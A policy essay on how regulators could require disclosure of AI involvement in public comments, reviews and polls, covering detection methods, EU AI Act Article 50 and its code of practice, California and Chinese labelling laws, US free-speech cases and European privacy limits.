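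Groups have tried both a lawsuit and a public comment to find out how agencies use AI. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Education Department to make it disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking, after the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments. Governing for Impact instead submitted its questions as a public comment on a proposed rule about federal employment. Ascher reasons that an agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure, even if the law doesn't require it to disclose everything the comment requests.

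## What regulators can require

A disclosure rule is only useful if someone can tell who is breaking it. That depends on the methods available, which establish different facts at different costs:

| Method | Facts it can establish | Signals it works on | Who must cooperate | How it fails | Cost to honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | AI involvement; usually the model's maker; a little about how much AI wrote | Longer reviews and comments | AI companies, which mark the text and control the detectors | Short text, rewriting, unmarked models | People who use AI to translate look the same as fakes |
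| Style detection | AI involvement; sometimes how much AI wrote and which company's model | Longer reviews and comments | Nobody | Short text, disguised text, new models | False accusations, above all of people who had AI polish their words |
| Behavioural fingerprinting | Automation, which may not be AI; a shared but unnamed operator | All four, for whoever runs the site or exchange | The collector, which holds the data | Agents that imitate people | Less privacy; wrong flags for people who use screen readers |
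| Identity attestation | Agent identifiers: AI involvement and operator. Hardware attestation: the model. Personhood credentials: none of the five, only that a person is taking part | All four, where contributors sign in | Issuers, collectors and contributors | Rented credentials; agents that don't sign | Exclusion of people without documents or devices; less anonymity |
| Declaration | All five, if the person declaring is honest and knows the answer | All four | The contributor or publisher | False or mistaken answers | Less trust in people who admit using AI |

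Contributors' own declarations cover the most facts but give the weakest proof. Methods that don't depend on a contributor's honesty mostly establish that software was used. None shows whose view a contribution expresses, so a regulator who wants to know that has to ask the people concerned.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 gives duties to *providers*, which offer an AI system under their own name, and *deployers*, which use one professionally. Three of the duties matter here:

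- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

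All three began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, changed one date. It gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension has now ended. Breaking Article 50 can cost a large company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

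The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them.

The guidelines don't require a mark on very short outputs, such as single words or a few numbers, or on actions that people don't directly perceive, such as an agent's clicks in a browser. A star rating or a ticked box therefore needs no mark. The guidelines also exempt grammar correction and translation, though Anthropic's watermark appears in translations too.

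The most useful provision for collectors requires an agent to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Its provider must build it to do so wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. Collectors would then learn whom the agent is acting for, which watermarks can't reveal. However, the duty covers only direct, two-way exchanges with people. It would apply to an agent that answers a telephone interviewer's questions, but probably not to one that fills in a web survey, because that agent exchanges information with a form.

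Several important actors also have no duties as deployers:

- People who use AI in a purely personal capacity.
- Platforms that only host what others create. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content.
- Companies that commission an advertising agency without controlling whether or how it uses AI.

A hotel owner who pays a marketing agency for fake reviews could therefore fall outside Article 50, even if the agency's AI agents write all of them. Consumer law would still forbid the reviews.

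If the tobacco company offered its letter-writing tool for a consultation today under its own name, it would count as a provider under the rules and would have to ensure that longer letters carried a mark. It could rely on the model supplier's watermark, which would show that AI wrote the letter but not that a tobacco company supplied the tool. The smokers who sent the letters would not have to disclose anything.

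Article 50 doesn't require a collector to publish how much of a total came from AI. Its closest rule covers public-interest text. An agency that published an AI-written summary of public comments would have to label the summary unless someone had properly reviewed it, including checking the facts. The label would apply only to the summary's wording, so readers still wouldn't know who wrote the comments. If a journalist covered a simulated poll in an article written without AI, Article 50 probably wouldn't require a label.

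### The code of practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) covers the technical side. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) reports that 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers by 18 November.

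Signatories to the code must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The code expects this threshold to fall as methods improve. Until then, most product reviews and nearly all written survey answers are short enough to go unmarked.

Companies must normally offer detectors to the public for free. But watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so companies may restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

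By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to use different companies' detectors together. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use. If every company used signposts, a collector could run one detector on each comment instead of five, which would avoid accumulating false positives from all five.

The code does less to establish the other facts. Naming the AI system, its provider or the model is optional, and plain text can't carry that metadata anyway. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that an early draft required deployers to distinguish "AI-assisted" from "fully AI-generated" content. The final code dropped that requirement, although it offers separate icons for generated and modified content. The line is hard to draw, but a reader of a consultation would often want to know whether AI assisted with a text or generated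 all of it.

Bontcheva and colleagues also judged that detectors that work without marks were too immature to meet the Act's standards. Tests of newer models suggest that this is no longer true for long English text, though it still is for short or disguised text.

### California and China

California has two relevant laws. The first, the AI Transparency Act, was amended in October 2025 and has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must provide a free detection tool and put hidden records in images, video and audio. The records must name the provider and the system's version, which the EU's code leaves optional. The Act doesn't cover text, so it would help identify the system that made a photograph in a kettle review, but not one that wrote the review itself.

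California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using an automated account to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, unless the account clearly discloses that it is a bot. The law applies to text of any length, so it can cover a two-line fake review that is too short to watermark. It doesn't apply when a person pastes in AI text by hand. It also doesn't cover comments on proposed regulations, because they influence officials rather than elections.

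China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and place duties along the whole chain. AI services must put a visible notice on generated text and record its origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then sort what they find into three grades:

1. AI-generated, if the metadata confirms it.
2. Possibly AI-generated, if the metadata doesn't but the user declares it.
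3. Suspected AI-generated, if there is neither but the platform finds a visible label or other traces.

Grading is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, because readers can see how strong the evidence is. A platform that grades every review could easily publish the number in each grade, but the measures don't require it to. Pasting plain text into a form removes the metadata. A user can also delete the visible notice before pasting, although the measures forbid doing so maliciously.

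| Law | Text | Short text | Agents' actions | Aggregated signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No mark needed under 200 tokens | Disclosure in direct exchanges with people; no marks on clicks | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | No | No | No |
| California bot disclosure law | Yes, for deception in sales and elections | Yes | Yes, if an automated account communicates with people | No |
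| China's labelling measures | Yes | Yes | No, only content | No |

The US Congress could override California's laws through *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and at the end of 2025 no federal statute had displaced either California law. This part of the American rules is the most likely to have changed during 2026.

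### Free speech in the United States

American courts give more protection to political speech than to advertising, and this affects what a government can make people disclose.

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio. Some were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It treated an author's decision to stay anonymous as part of what the author chooses to say, and noted that Ohio had other laws against fraud.

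A rule that made everyone who comments on a regulation prove their identity publicly would face a serious challenge under this decision. Requiring commenters to state whether they used AI would reveal much less about them, but it would still force them to add something to a political message.

The Court has been more lenient where a signature has legal force. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states can generally publish the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because this helps expose fraud. Enough signatures can put a law to a vote, but no number of comments obliges an agency to change a rule. The case for checking identities is therefore stronger for signals that work as formal counts than for public comments.

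For advertising, the main case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what a business is offering, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. The Court limited this power in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned a California law requiring licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court considered the law probably unconstitutional because the notice concerned services the centres didn't provide and a controversial subject.

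The first rulings on AI labels suggest that courts will strike down badly designed labeling requirements. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the creator of an AI parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement challenged a California law on deceptive election content. The law required parodies to carry a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, so the label could fill the screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a related duty on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. These are trial court decisions about political videos, so they don't settle the law for reviews.

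The California law at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to composition disclosure. It required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to take positions on contested political questions.

An "AI share" is less political, but it may not be purely factual, since the kettle's share could be 37%, 7% or 2% depending on the cutoff. A rule requiring a shop to publish its method, its cutoff and the number of reviews it flagged would be easier to defend than one requiring it to declare a percentage of its reviews "fake". The government's case is also stronger because the shop uses the reviews to sell kettles. An honest customer isn't selling anything, so a duty on customers to label their own reviews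 would be harder to justify than a duty on the manufacturer.

A government agency has no such objection when the law requires it to describe its own consultation. Legislators who want disclosure of which AI systems contributed could start with agency consultations.

### Privacy law in Europe

European privacy law restricts how a collector gathers its evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to personal data that reveals political opinions, as consultation responses often do. An agency that runs named responses through a detector needs a legal basis and should use no more data than the task requires. Separate rules usually require a website to get consent before it reads information from someone's device, unless it needs that information to provide the service. Behavioural fingerprinting often depends on information from the device.

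Privacy law also limits what a mark can reveal. Under European Commission guidelines, marking should show how content was made, not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark containing a customer's account number would be hard to reconcile with that. The same guidelines require an AI agent to name the person it acts for when it deals with people directly, so an agency in Europe may have a better chance of identifying that person by asking the agent than by examining its text.

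The human rights group WITNESS (2026) objected that the metadata rules in the March draft of the code didn't address privacy. The final code asks companies to leave private information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user requests it. It also requires detection services to delete submitted text immediately after testing it, which should reassure an agency that sends comments to an AI company for testing.

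### Five duties and how to check them

**Marking by AI providers** is the easiest duty to check because a regulator can do it without involving any contributor. The regulator can generate a few hundred texts with a company's product and run the company's detector on them. If the company reports that its detector catches 80% of 200-token passages, a test on 400 passages would measure the real rate to within about four percentage points. Such tests would be valuable because the code lets companies use their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

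Marking reveals less when people want to hide their use of AI. The guidelines apply Article 50 to AI systems, including open-source ones, but not directly to the models inside them, so people can still run open-weight models without marking the output.

**Declaration by contributors** is much harder to enforce. Fewer than a quarter of the cancer researchers who used AI declared it, even though their publisher required them to. A regulator can't investigate millions of reviewers, but it can easily check whether a form includes a question about AI use. A better rule would require collectors to ask contributors what AI did, and would reserve penalties for businesses that lie about who is speaking.

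**Requiring bulk submitters and agents to identify themselves** works where they have to use a controlled channel, such as an interface that requires a key. An agency could require anyone who submits more than 100 comments for other people to name the organisation paying for the comments. The threshold would have to apply to the whole campaign, because if it applied to each account, a campaign could send 10,000 comments through 100 accounts without identifying itself.

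The agency could check the supporters' names by contacting a random sample. Paid campaigns also have a weaker claim to anonymity than McIntyre did. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required paid lobbyists to register and disclose who paid them. H.R. 9643, by contrast, would label mass comments but not a fabricated campaign whose letters all differ.

**Records that only a supervisor sees** suit markets, where traders can lose their licences. They could also work for campaign tools like the tobacco company's. The company would have to log how each letter was produced, and a regulator could compare a sample of the logs with the letters received. China already has a similar rule. An AI service there may supply content without a visible label if a user asks, but it must keep a log for at least six months.

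A disclosure rule can be unlawful even if the regulator keeps the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had collected names from every charity but rarely used them to start an investigation. Requiring companies to produce records when a regulator has a specific reason to ask would be legally safer than requiring them to submit everything. It would also fit better with European limits on how long companies can keep personal data.

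**Requiring collectors to publish an estimated AI share** is the only one of the five options that gives readers the information directly, but a collector can lower the figure by using a poor detector. Suppose a shop flags 2% of its reviews, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If the detector catches 90% of AI reviews, the estimated share is about 1.1%. If it catches only 20%, the same number of flags implies a share of about 5.3%. The shop should therefore have to publish both error rates and explain how it measured them.

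An auditor could test a shop's claims about how well it detects AI-written reviews by secretly submitting 200 of them and counting how many the shop flags. If the shop caught 120, its true detection rate for reviews like these would probably be between 53% and 67%. The shop would then delete the test reviews. Where nobody can measure the error rates, the shop should be allowed to answer "unknown".

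### A sample statement for a consultation

Here is what an agency might publish after consulting on a power limit for electric kettles. All the figures are invented:

> We received 12,400 submissions. This was not a vote, and the people who responded may not represent the public. Two organisations submitted 3,000 letters for their supporters: the Kettle Makers' Association (2,100, all against the limit) and Quiet Kitchens (900, all in favour). We verified the organisations' identities, but not every supporter's. We excluded 1,400 submissions because they answered questions that the form never displayed. We don't know who sent them or whether AI wrote them. Of the other 8,000 submissions, 58% supported the limit, or 61% without those that our AI detector flagged. We could test only the 5,000 longest for AI writing, and the detector flagged 1,150 of them. In earlier tests, it had wrongly flagged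 1% of 2,000 comments from 2019 and caught 85% of 500 AI comments that we generated. We therefore estimate that AI wrote about 26% of the longer submissions. If the detector caught only half of the AI-written submissions, the share would be about 45%. Some flagged comments may be people's own views that AI reworded. We don't know which AI systems people used. We contacted the senders of 200 of the 8,000 submissions, chosen at random. Of the 120 who replied, six said they hadn't sent a comment. Staff used a language model to group similar comments and read every comment themselves.

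Reporting both estimates, 26% and 45%, is more informative than reporting a single figure with a margin of error. A margin of error reflects only chance variation, which is about two points for the 26% estimate, so it would make that estimate look far more certain than it is.

### The case against mandates

Compulsory checks can exclude people the signal is supposed to represent, such as those who have no suitable phone or who rely on an agent to fill in forms. A regulator would have to measure how many people the checks excluded as well as how many fakes they prevented.

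False accusations also become more serious when the law requires collectors to act on them. Suppose a rule made Amazon remove every review that a detector flagged, and 100 million of its reviews in a year had enough text to test. With a false positive rate of 1%, Amazon would remove about a million reviews written by people. Regulators can mostly avoid this by requiring an estimate of how many reviews AI wrote, instead of the removal of individual reviews.

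Cost is a stronger objection for small collectors. If a town council received 100 comments, five of them written by AI, it could pay for a detector known to miss only 10% of AI text and wrongly flag only 1% of human text. Even then, the estimated AI share would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, giving a range of roughly zero to 10%. Since most consultations are small, a rule could reasonably apply only to those with more than a few thousand contributions.

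PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta signed the EU's code but warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", and that Google warned about added regulatory complexity. The concern about labels is reasonable, although both companies would save money under lighter rules. According to Freshfields, icons with a word such as "modified" worked better in the EU's tests than icons without one. The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icons, not whether they judged a poll or a rating more accurately afterwards.

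Labels can also make people trust a signal too much. A shop might truthfully announce that it found AI text in only 1% of its reviews, when most of them were too short to test and the detector missed anything disguised. Shoppers would probably conclude that people wrote the other 99%, and the shop would have little reason to correct them. A rule that requires a percentage should therefore also require the collector to state, in the same size type, how many contributions it couldn't test.
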